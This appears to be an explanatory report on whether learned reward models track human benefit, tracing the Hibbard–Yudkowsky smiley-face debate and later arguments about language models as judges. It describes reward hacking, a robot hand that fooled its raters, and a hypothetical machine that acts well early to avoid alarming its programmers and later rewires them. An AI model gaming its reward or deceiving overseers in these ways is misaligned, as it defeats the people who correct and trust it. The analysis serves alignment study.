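# Checking whether an AI's learned reward detector tracks friendliness

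## What a reward detector is and what it is meant to track

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed a way to make very capable machines care about people. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into a far more intelligent machine as its innate values, so that human happiness reinforced its behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

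The arrangement is now ordinary engineering, though people still argue over whether that plan would end well. It has three parts. A *reward* is a number that sets how strongly training encourages the behaviour that came just before it. A *policy* is the system that acts, in practice a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. A *detector* is the learned component that supplies the reward by scoring a situation or something the policy has produced. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many trials until it favours actions that earn a high reward on average.

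In a video game, a programmer can use the game's own score as the reward. Nobody can write a formula for happiness, or for a good answer to a medical question, so designers collect examples and fit a neural network, the reward detector, to them. The *intended notion* is whatever the designers want the network to respond to, and the *true reward* is the score that the intended notion would give. Nobody can look up the true reward except in artificial experiments.

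### Turning comparisons into a score

Today's reward detectors are usually *reward models*, and they are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer, so annotators compare pairs of answers to the same question. Engineers build the reward model from a language model by replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the network condenses the question and answer into 4,096 numbers, and the new layer can be just a weighted sum of them.

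One example of the input is a pair of answers from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions can change and a suggestion to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

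P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the detector's scores for the two answers. Suppose a half-trained detector gives the Ramaphosa answer (A) 2.0 and the Zuma answer (B) 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the detector in effect predicts that annotators would pick A 82% of the time. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the annotator's actual choice. The annotator picked A, so the penalty is about 0.20, and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18, the penalty would be 1.70, and the push would be about four and a half times as strong.

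The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 0.82. A score of 2.0 therefore means "better than an answer to the same question that scores 0.5", not "good" or "friendly". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". Because annotators compare answers to the same question, training also doesn't determine how scores for different questions relate to one another.

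The label also carries very little information. The Ramaphosa answer is correct, but it is longer, more polite and more hedged as well, and the annotator's click doesn't record which of these qualities mattered. Training fits a score to thousands of such clicks, and length may account for many of them. A feature like length, which correlates with the intended notion in the training data but may not elsewhere, is called a *proxy*.

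Once the reward model exists, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, engineers usually subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that without this penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without really improving. This is commonly called *reward hacking*.

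### Written criteria with a learned judge

A newer kind of detector uses a rubric, a list of criteria written by designers or another model. A language model judges how well a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a rubric for one question as a specific instance of a "constitution", a fixed set of principles for all questions. The policy still trains against the reward with the same kind of objective, including the penalty for drifting away.

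*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment using 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria written by experts. The experimenters used a Gemini model's scores as the reward for 50 training steps. The average rubric score on 81 prompts kept out of training rose modestly, from 0.756 to 0.795, but the experimenters had also used those prompts to choose which version of the policy to keep. They then had a different judge score freshly generated answers. The result was in the same direction but too weak to settle whether the policy had improved or had merely adapted to the Gemini judge.

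Hibbard would have found rubric training odd because it uses learned recognition to apply written rules, and he wanted learned recognition to replace them. He rejected laws for robots, such as Isaac Asimov's, because laws are inevitably ambiguous and somebody has to use judgement to apply them. Readers can inspect a rubric's criteria, which is an advantage over a bare number, but a neural network still decides what counts as "honest" or "considerate" in a particular response.

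Hibbard's detector would also have observed people, which would have given it some information about how the machine's actions affected them. A reward model or rubric judge normally scores the response itself, so the score doesn't change if the advice later harms someone.

### What "friendly" means

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Its glossary describes Friendliness as the actions, behaviours and outcomes that a human would view as benevolent. Roughly, the AI does what a person asks as long as that hurts nobody else, and it doesn't cause involuntary pain or death. Friendliness in this literature therefore has little to do with whether an AI has a warm manner. Yudkowsky chose the term so as not to imply any particular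 mechanism, such as a copy of human friendship instincts.

Yudkowsky also declined to define Friendliness by any such list. In *Creating Friendly AI*, the AI treats its goals as hypotheses about Friendliness that might be wrong, and what the programmers tell it as evidence. If a recogniser were hard-wired instead, its output would define what the machine values, so the machine would have no standard by which that output could be wrong. Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) moved the target to considered judgement, roughly what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more the people we wish we were. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request without getting him the diamond he wants.

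Somebody who actually has to build a detector needs a target that annotators or sensors can get at, and there are several on offer:

- *Displayed happiness*: the person smiles, laughs or sounds pleased.
- *Momentary approval*: the person, asked now, rates the response highly.
- *Long-term life satisfaction*: years later, the person reports that life is going well.
- *Considered judgement*: the person would endorse the response after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over.

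These four targets often agree, so they are easy to confuse, but four detectors that each measured one of them perfectly would train rather different assistants. For example, somebody who plans to leave a salaried job and open a restaurant might ask an assistant to look over a business plan in which an arithmetic error makes the restaurant look profitable. Jokes about the catering trade might get the biggest laugh, and warm praise for the plan might get the best rating. If the person would be more content in the salaried job, an answer that exaggerates the risks and scares them out of the idea would do most for their life satisfaction. Their considered judgement might favour an answer that points out the error and leaves the decision to them, even if they end up less content.

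Hibbard's original article suggested several targets: expressions of happiness, predictions of future happiness, and measures of quality of life such as health and wealth. Hibbard also warned against relying only on average human happiness, since a machine could raise the average through the deaths of unhappy people. Designers therefore have to decide how to combine measures across people, as well as what to measure for each person.

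### Three questions that people run together

"Does the detector track friendliness?" contains at least three separate questions:

1. Do the labels express the intended notion?
2. Does the detector reproduce what the labels were meant to express, on new cases?
3. Does the policy do what the detector rewards?

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the problems along similar lines, into those with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. In one case they recount, the fault was in the labels. Researchers wanted to train a robotic hand to grasp an object, and annotators judged its attempts from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the annotators' viewpoint and the object instead of towards the object, because the annotators couldn't tell the difference. A detector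 that copied those annotators perfectly would have rewarded the same behavior. Casper and colleagues describe the general problem as a gap "between what is good and what is evaluated positively".

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller judging text may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong. More careful labelling would fix some of this but not all of it, because some errors in a text are hard to find even with plenty of time. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, with no time limit.

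Even if every label is right, the detector can still fail, because many scoring rules fit the same labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry reward models tend to pick up surface correlations, since they learn from patterns across many similar examples rather than the criteria that decide a particular one. If the better answer in the training pairs is usually the longer one, a detector that mostly measures length will rank most of those pairs correctly, but it will also tend to give long, wrong answers high scores.

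The policy can also fail to earn the full reward, even when everyone is satisfied with the detector. After the *Autorubric* training run, 30 of the 81 responses earned a perfect score, up from 21, so the other 51 still missed something the detector would have rewarded.

Evidence about one of these questions may not settle the others. A graph of reward rising during training is evidence about the policy, but not about whether the reward was a good one to train on. High agreement between a detector and fresh human labels is evidence about the detector, but the robotic hand's detector could have matched such labels perfectly. The failures also interact. A weak policy can make a bad detector look harmless because it never finds the responses that the detector overrates. A better training algorithm can then make the outcome worse by finding them.

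### Distribution shift

Checking a detector on new cases is difficult because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases the detector was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. Distribution shift has three main sources.

Users ask questions that the annotators never saw. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys detectors for reasoning tasks and finds that many still handle such questions poorly. Their performance can drop when the subject, the difficulty or just the format of the reasoning changes.

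The same input can come to mean something different when the world changes. Suppose people started talking through animated avatars that smile by default. A smile detector would still receive smiling faces, but those faces would no longer indicate that a person is happy. Hibbard came to see this as a weakness of a fixed recogniser. In a 2006 mailing-list message, *Re: Two draft papers*, he quoted his 2004 paper, which recommended that the recognition of happiness keep learning because the world changes, "especially under the influence of machine intelligence".

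Training moves the policy towards whatever the detector scores highly, including anything it scores highly by mistake. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) distinguishes the distribution on which the reward model was trained from the *policy-induced distribution*, which is the cases that the trained policy produces.

Suppose that 1% of the responses in the training data are flattering falsehoods. The detector gives each of these a score of 1 when the true reward is 0, and it scores everything else correctly. Its average error is 0.01, and tests on similar data will show 99% accuracy. If a policy is then trained against the detector until half of the policy's responses are flattering falsehoods, the average error on its responses will be 0.5, fifty times larger, even though the detector hasn't changed.

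Tang and colleagues prove a general limit on this kind of damage. The gap between the average reward the policy appears to earn and the average true reward is at most C × √L. L is the detector's mean squared error on its training distribution, and C measures how far the policy-induced distribution has moved from that distribution. In the example √L is 0.1 and C comes to about 5.02, so the limit is about 0.50, almost exactly the damage done. They also show that C is no larger than the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in the policy's responses, which helps when somebody is trying to work out what went wrong. (The true reward stays fixed in their analysis, so a changed world doesn't appear in it.)

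More comparisons of the same kind don't necessarily help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a detector that cannot represent human preferences exactly. Such a detector fits best on responses from the early policy that supplied its data, and even unlimited data from that policy may not lead to the best policy later on. Tang and colleagues' limit also applies only if the training data includes some of each kind of response the policy ends up producing. If the policy produced flattering falsehoods but the annotators had never seen one, C would be infinite, and even perfect accuracy on the training cases would put no useful limit on how badly the detector could misjudge the policy.

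## The smiley-face argument and its critics

The longest-running objection to Hibbard's plan dates from May 2003, when Yudkowsky, on a mailing list about superintelligent AI, challenged supporters of regulation to name one enforceable rule that would make such AI safer. Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10^15 operations per second, must have human happiness as its only initial source of reward. Experts in human behaviour would train a recogniser, like the one in his 2001 plan, to score happiness. Yudkowsky answered that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the rule just as well, and that the machine would seem to work until it could replace people with them.

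Hibbard replied that the smiley-face argument described a reflex, not an intelligent mind. He argued that a baby starts out valuing warmth, milk, touch and smiles, and that these simple values grow into love as the baby builds a model of its mother. An intelligent machine would likewise learn to connect human happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. Hibbard added that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that his model of the world had never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

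The analogy shows that humans can start from simple rewards and end up caring about something richer, but not that other kinds of learner would. In Hibbard's design, the recogniser's output was the reward, so a better model of the world would help the machine predict its reward without changing what produced it.

The mannequins became smiley faces in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky (2007) wrote for a 2008 book and circulated in draft in 2006. The chapter treats the outcome as a technical failure: the code runs exactly as written but doesn't do what its programmers think it does. In *Magical Categories*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky gave a fuller version, which rests on four premises:

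1. Any set of training examples fits many different concepts.
2. Which of them a machine learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the built-in tendencies that make a learner prefer some rules to others.
3. The boundary people want depends on their values, and the examples don't display most of those values.
4. A powerful enough machine will reach cases where the learned concept and the intended one come apart.

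### Counting concepts

A 256-by-256 image has 65,536 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept here is a rule that sorts every possible image into "smile" or "not a smile", and there are 2^(2^65536) such rules. Yudkowsky had introduced this kind of count a few months earlier, in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*. LessWrong's reference entry *Superexponential Conceptspace* generalizes it to n yes-or-no properties, which allow 2^n descriptions and 2^(2^n) concepts.

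There are 16 possible black-and-white images of 2 by 2 pixels, and 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts, each a different way of sorting those images into smiles and non-smiles. Suppose somebody labels 10 of the images. Each of the other 6 could still be a smile or not, which leaves 2^6 = 64 concepts that fit every label. Any one of those 6 images is a smile under 32 of these concepts and not a smile under the other 32. The labels alone therefore give no information about an unlabelled image, and a learner with no bias would need a label for every image before it knew the concept.

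No real learner is like that. Almost all of the 2^(2^65536) concepts sort images in a way that no short rule could describe, and a neural network would practically never settle on one of those. The size of the number is therefore no guide to how often a network will go wrong. What the count does establish is that something other than the labels has to choose among the concepts that fit, and it leaves open whether that something chooses well. (*Identifiability* is the formal name for the question of whether any amount of the available data could single out the right detector.)

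### Smiles, cats and galaxies

Yudkowsky's main example has two datasets. The machine trains on the first while it is less intelligent than a person and encounters the second after it becomes superintelligent. He lists two ways of sorting the items but doesn't name the rules behind them, which this report calls "smiling person" and "smile shape".

| Items | When the machine meets them | "Smiling person" | "Smile shape" |
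|---|---|---|---|
| 3 smiles | In training | Yes | Yes |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, a boat and a car | In training | No | No |
| 1 smile | Later | Yes | Yes |
| 2 frowns, 2 cats, 2 galaxies and 2 nanofactories | Later | No | No |
| 2 molecular smiley faces | Later | No | Yes |

Both rules sort all 11 training items correctly. They also agree on 9 of the 11 later items and differ only on the molecular smiley faces. There are 2^11 = 2,048 ways to sort the later items, and all are compatible with the training labels.

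More data would rule out some of the rival concepts that fit the training data. Yudkowsky used an earlier version of the example in a June 2006 email, which Hibbard later put online with the rest of their exchange. The negative examples in that version were dogs instead of the frowns used in 2008, so "human face" would also have fitted the data. Adding frowns rules out that concept but doesn't separate smiling people from smile shapes. To do that, somebody has to think of including drawings, masks or dolls, and then whatever else a superintelligent machine might one day build.

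### The tank story

Yudkowsky's evidence that networks make this kind of mistake was a story. In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of empty forest, trained the network on half of each set and kept the rest for testing. The network sorted the remaining photographs perfectly, but when the Pentagon ran its own tests, it did no better than chance. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the empty ones from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers' test hadn't exposed the problem because the photographs they kept for it had the same flaw.

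Yudkowsky warned that the tank story might not be true and said he had never found an original source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation that collects versions going back to 1992, concludes that it probably never happened as told. The tanks stood in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others, while one author blamed the angle of the shadows before and after lunch, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed a difference in how the film was developed. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate search for the source, quotes a 1992 version that already calls the story a "legend".

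The tank story most likely began with a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about early research on recognising tanks. The surviving accounts of one such project contain no mention of a failure, and its researchers had already looked at ways to remove differences in brightness from their photographs.

A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, has a real source, but the researchers had built in the flaw on purpose to see whether people would notice it. Minsky gave a first-hand account of a genuine mistake. A friend in Italy had trained a machine to tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students, and Minsky noticed that the notes in one corner of each page were enough to separate the two sets. The friend checked and agreed that the machine had been using those notes.

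*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* accepts that biased datasets are a real problem but argues that the tank story exaggerates it. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't logically depend on the story, since the two datasets illustrate the same point. Without the story, though, there is less evidence about how often competent engineers miss such a flaw.

### What the labels leave out

Yudkowsky argues that a molecular smiley face seems obviously different from a smile because people draw on what they want the machine to do. This makes it hard for them to see how a clever machine could confuse the two. Someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, though she is only paint. What counts as a smile depends on the purpose of the classification, and the pixels contain no information about that purpose.

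His other example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought a long court battle over whether to keep her alive. If a machine learned the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greeks, no amount of such data would help it decide whether ending Schiavo's life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not affect how anyone labeled the pictures.

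This argument is convincing for pictures of ancient Greeks, but its strength depends on what the machine learns from. Written arguments about Schiavo's case contain the considerations that the pictures lack. The smiley face is a weaker example than the Schiavo case, because people already have a firm view about whether a drawing is a happy person, and a designer who thought to ask them would learn it in minutes.

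### What a stronger machine would find

This would matter little if the machine never came across a molecular smiley face, but Yudkowsky worries that a machine rewarded for smiles will look for ways to produce more of them. While it is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing people, so rewarding "smiling person" and rewarding "smile shape" lead to the same behaviour, and its engineers see nothing wrong. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, it can turn the matter in one contented person into an enormous number of tiny smiley faces. This is a distribution shift in which the policy-induced distribution comes to consist almost entirely of cases the detector gets wrong.

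In another email on Hibbard's site, Yudkowsky added that correction would come too late. People would frown at the result, but a vast number of tiny smiley faces would outweigh their frowns. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that the few smiles a machine could earn from its programmers would hardly count if it expected to make so many later, so it would behave well early on mainly to avoid alarming them.

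Yudkowsky then supposes that Hibbard gets a recogniser that agrees with him about every human facial expression. He thinks the result would still be terrible, because the machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. In this case the detector identifies smiles correctly, but smiles are the wrong target. Another commenter thought molecular smiley faces were a very poor example and suggested an AI that drugs the water supply and leaves everyone profoundly content. That outcome is harder to blame on bad recognition, since the people really would feel happy.

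### Hibbard's replies

When the draft chapter appeared in June 2006, Hibbard objected that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build recognisers that read faces, voices and body language better than people do. Such a recogniser, he argued, "will certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures of smiley faces. He thought Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation of the idea and then blamed the idea. He also complained that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of neural network. Reinforcement learning is a general framework, and he believed human brains are an example of it.

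In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's scenario is contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Hibbard correctly pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn that difference.

He also asked for a harder test. If Yudkowsky had to rely on an example, Hibbard wrote, he should use a machine with these features:

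- It recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning as people change.
- It counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so that killing unhappy people never pays.
- It combines people's happiness in a way that gives it no reason simply to raise or lower their number.
- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrates on people who need help.
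- It models what makes each person happy in the long term, and how people affect one another's happiness.

The list's rule about the dead closes a loophole that Hibbard had warned about in 2001, so Yudkowsky undersold the list when he compared it to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. But the list assumes a recogniser as accurate as a human, and the dispute was about whether training would produce one that stays accurate in unfamiliar cases.

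Yudkowsky's main answer was that Hibbard had confused telling things apart with classifying them. Any two different images are different strings of ones and zeros, so a computer can tell them apart by comparing the strings. Classifying them means deciding which ones belong together, and no image comes with a tag that gives the answer. If the Army had wanted a weather detector and had used the same photographs and labels, a network that learned to find tanks would have looked stupid. Yudkowsky wrote that a network "the size of a planet" would have failed in the same way as the Army's if it had learned from the same examples.

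There is therefore no contradiction, because a machine can know that a molecular smiley face isn't a person and still receive reward for making one. Hibbard's 2001 plan left the recognition to "relatively simple machines". The intelligence that controls the galaxy would be in the policy, and the detector could be far cruder. But whether a bigger network would repeat a smaller one's mistake depends on the bigger network's inductive bias, and Yudkowsky offered no evidence about that.

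### Letting people correct the definition

By 2006 Hibbard no longer defended hard-wired recognition. His 2004 paper had proposed two sets of learning processes that run at the same time. One set learns to recognise people and their happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognises reinforces what it learns. The other learns how to act, and its reward is human happiness as the first set defines it.

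In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky objected that the machine would now need a concept of agreement, and that this concept had the same problem. Tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement.

Hibbard answered three days later with his strongest argument. People constantly rely on classifying things as others do to understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent machine that is rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications will learn to classify as they do. It may disagree with them on ambiguous cases, where people also disagree with each other, but hardly anyone would classify a molecular smiley face as a human being.

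People learn what a smile is from a modest number of examples, so a suitable inductive bias must exist, and a reward for agreement would push a machine towards it. The counting argument does not imply that such a bias is rare among capable learners.

Yudkowsky held to his objection. Two years later, in *Magical Categories*, he imagined the machine mass-producing things it put in the same category as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

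The strength of the objection depends on how quickly the machine's abilities grow. If they grow slowly, people will object to the first few odd cases and correct the definition before much harm is done. Yudkowsky's scenario requires the abilities to grow faster than people can make these corrections. Even with slow growth, training can reward agreement only on cases that people have judged, and they may judge badly. For example, annotators approved of the robotic hand that moved between the camera and the object.

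The design also has a circularity that neither of them discussed in these emails. The people whose agreement shapes the recogniser are the ones it already recognises as people. If it ever admitted a mannequin to that group, the mannequin's apparent agreement would count towards the definition of happiness, and perhaps towards the definition of a person as well. (In 2012 Hibbard conceded a different error in his proposal, which concerned a system's influence over its own reward.)

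### Would a clever machine notice the mistake?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sided with Hibbard and made the objection more general. The nanny is a machine programmed to maximise human pleasure, and it decides to put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore writes that most people would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and that it is therefore odd to call a machine superintelligent when it reaches the same conclusion.

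Loosemore argues that such a machine would know that its abstract concepts are vague, that its knowledge can go out of date, that its probabilities contain errors, and that limited resources force it to cut its reasoning short. If its programmers then told it that the drip plan conflicted with what they intended and that a design error must be to blame, it could go ahead only by treating its own conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and argues that no coherent superintelligence could accept the doctrine while knowing how fallible it was.

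He blames the mistake on picturing AI as a logic engine built around an explicit goal statement. He points out that nobody had come close to building a general intelligence that way, while about seven billion human minds already worked on a different design. He thinks human minds satisfy a great many weak constraints at once, so no single definition can override everything else a person knows. Neural networks are closer to this than to a logic engine because they spread each concept over many units, but a reward model still reduces everything to a single number.

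The standard reply is that a machine can know what somebody meant without being built to pursue it. The kinds of fallibility Loosemore lists all concern beliefs and reasoning. Suppose the machine's reward is its detector's output, and it correctly predicts that the drip will earn the highest score. When the programmers protest, it can accept that they meant something else, update its beliefs about them, and still choose the drip without making any error about what its detector rewards. Yudkowsky had written in 2006 that nobody hands the AI its code to look over and return if the code does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." Similarly, people can learn that humans evolved a taste for sugar when calories were scarce and still like sugar.

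So the machine in the story needn't believe it is infallible, and it has no contradiction to discover. This also undercuts Loosemore's most optimistic conclusion, that even a badly designed machine would notice the flaw and redesign itself to be safe.

Loosemore's practical suggestion is stronger. He proposes "checking code", a component that compares the machine's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a check of this kind "an extremely good idea" in a 2011 paper, but warned that a machine whose goal was to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone before asking. He is right if the check is a condition that every plan must pass rather than one more score to increase, because the rewiring plan would then fail it. Engineers would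 still have to teach the machine which actions need approval and what counts as a free and informed answer. Those are learned categories too, so the machine could misjudge unfamiliar cases.

The reply to Loosemore also assumes that a machine's understanding of human wishes would come too late to shape its goals. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* explains that early writers thought a machine might become very capable quickly and unpredictably, so engineers would have to fix its goals before it had learned anything. Deep networks don't seem to improve in such sudden jumps while they are still below human level, so engineers may be able to let a network learn what people mean first and then use that understanding to set its goals.

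*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly argues that present-day AIs need some grasp of concepts like helpfulness and honesty from an early stage, because they begin by training on a huge amount of human writing, although they could grasp these concepts without being motivated by them. The designers of such a system have to connect the reward to a concept the network may already have, and then check that it is the right one, rather than convey "happiness" from scratch with a few thousand labelled faces.

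### How likely is the failure?

Hibbard and Loosemore do not refute the first two premises: many concepts fit any set of examples, and a learner's bias determines which one it learns. The premise that examples don't show the values behind a boundary holds for labelled photographs, but is much less certain for a machine trained on what people write about their values. The premise that a powerful machine will reach the bad cases is plausible if the machine searches hard for reward and is not corrected. For any other machine, "will" is too strong.

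Even if all four premises are accepted in some form, they don't establish how likely the smiley-face outcome is. For it to happen, the learned concept has to differ from the intended one somewhere that matters, the machine has to find and exploit that difference, and people have to fail to correct it in time. If each step has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 73%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of all three is 0.1%. Yudkowsky's examples are compatible with both figures, because an imagined case can show that a step is possible but not how likely it is.

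In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that which classification the AI chooses "is a property of how the AI performs induction". In 2008, no machine had a broad enough grasp of human concepts to make that property worth measuring. Some of the missing evidence can now be gathered, because anyone can describe a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces to a language model and ask whether the galaxy contains any happy people.

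## Whether language models already judge friendliness well enough

If somebody described a galaxy of molecular smiley faces to a current language model, it would almost certainly reply that nobody there is happy, because nobody is there. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that this sort of competence should change minds about how hard it is to specify human values. He was addressing Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The argument goes roughly like this:

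1. The institute's writers treated two tasks as hard: producing an explicit function that scores outcomes about as a person would, and getting a machine to pursue whatever that function scores highly.
2. A machine that merely understands human values doesn't supply the function, because it might lie when asked, or stay silent.
3. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, does answer. It can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person, at least when somebody describes them in text.
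4. A similar model that also handles images should therefore soon serve as an adequate function.
5. Making an AI care about the function's output is a separate problem, which GPT-4 doesn't solve.

The function in this argument is effectively a detector. Barnett also argued that an ordinary person's judgement is the right standard. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. Any adult could tell that this outcome is bad, so recognising it seems to require ordinary judgement rather than moral genius.

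*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further than Barnett, holding that we can now convey to a computer both what our words mean and what we prefer, which nobody could do ten years ago.

### What the critics replied

Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting the right content into the machine's goals rather than its beliefs. Barnett replied that he had never said otherwise, and that his point was about the function. Much of the exchange then concerned who had meant what years earlier, which matters little for building a detector.

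Bensinger's more important question is what designers gain by having an AI consult another AI, when they could already have it consult a human. Another comment in the discussion made the similar point that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good would also be very short, and it wouldn't solve the problem. A language model does have an advantage as a reward detector, because training may need millions of scores and a stranger on the phone can't supply that many. But if the stranger's verdicts aren't good enough to train against, a model's imitations of them won't be either.

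Soares focused on quality. He had no doubt that GPT-4 could say what to do in his example, where Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thought the difficulty was finding something that remains worth having when a very capable system pursues it as hard as it can. Suppose such a system tries to determine whether its goal is what people value or what they approve of. It can build something that looks good but isn't, and people's approval of it will then count as evidence for the wrong answer.

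Barnett asked for a prediction of what people could do in this area that models would still be unable to do in, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted that it would come up with anything like Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, though he called this only a tangential test. He added that ordinary people can't name a safe target directly either. So the two largely agreed about GPT-4 but disagreed about whether matching an ordinary person is enough. The answer depends on how accurate the judge remains when a policy trains against it.

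Another participant thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". The term could mean what people say they value when asked, or what they would endorse after long reflection that produced new ideas and arguments. GPT-4 could supply only the first. Barnett replied that a machine with a limited task needs much less than a complete theory of value. A machine meant to cure cancer, for example, has to recognize that killing the patients isn't a cure. That seems right, but a detector good enough for limited tasks may not be good enough for a machine that makes large decisions on everyone's behalf.

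### Armstrong and the small pale fellow

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that language models extend values badly to new situations. In his account, people who meet a strange case notice that it is strange, find the concepts that fit it, and weigh those concepts to reach a verdict. He thinks language models weigh concepts well but tend to accept whichever concepts the description suggests. A description that left out the central facts could make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or the reverse.

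Armstrong's illustration adapts an old story in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in response. In the version he gave Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow doesn't count as a real human, for being small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the definition. Claude agreed with the objector and took the fellow for a human. It even mentioned Diogenes and suggested that the first listener should have looked for a plucked bird.

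Armstrong's result shows very little because it comes from one prompt and one answer, with no other models and no people for comparison. "Fellow" usually means a person, so many human readers would probably have made the same mistake. Armstrong admits the wording was misleading and says this was the point. A useful test would need to include dozens of such descriptions, some with a disguised animal and some with a real person, and count false alarms as well as misses.

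A commenter pointed out that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words to go on. On that view, the problem is the model's limited input, and a camera might fix it. Armstrong accepted that a good scene describer would solve this case, but expected the combined system to fail on some other one. His trial can't decide between these views, but it illustrates that a detector that reads text can't recover facts the text leaves out, however much it knows about morality.

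Armstrong also makes a more general argument, independent of the chicken example. A machine can discover that it has a wrong belief about the physical world by making more observations, but extending a value to a new case involves moral choices that "don't come free from mere observations", as *Value generalisation theory of change* puts it. No instrument could detect that the machine had applied "person" too broadly. The paper also counts the familiar problem with proxies as a failure of this kind, because a proxy that worked where it was first defined became a target somewhere else.

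The argument explains why errors about values can go unnoticed. How often models make them is a question for experiments.

### Agreement on familiar cases

On familiar cases, language models' moral ratings agree very closely with people's on average. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall in exact proportion.) They tested four models on 30 of those scenarios and got correlations between 0.97 and 0.99.

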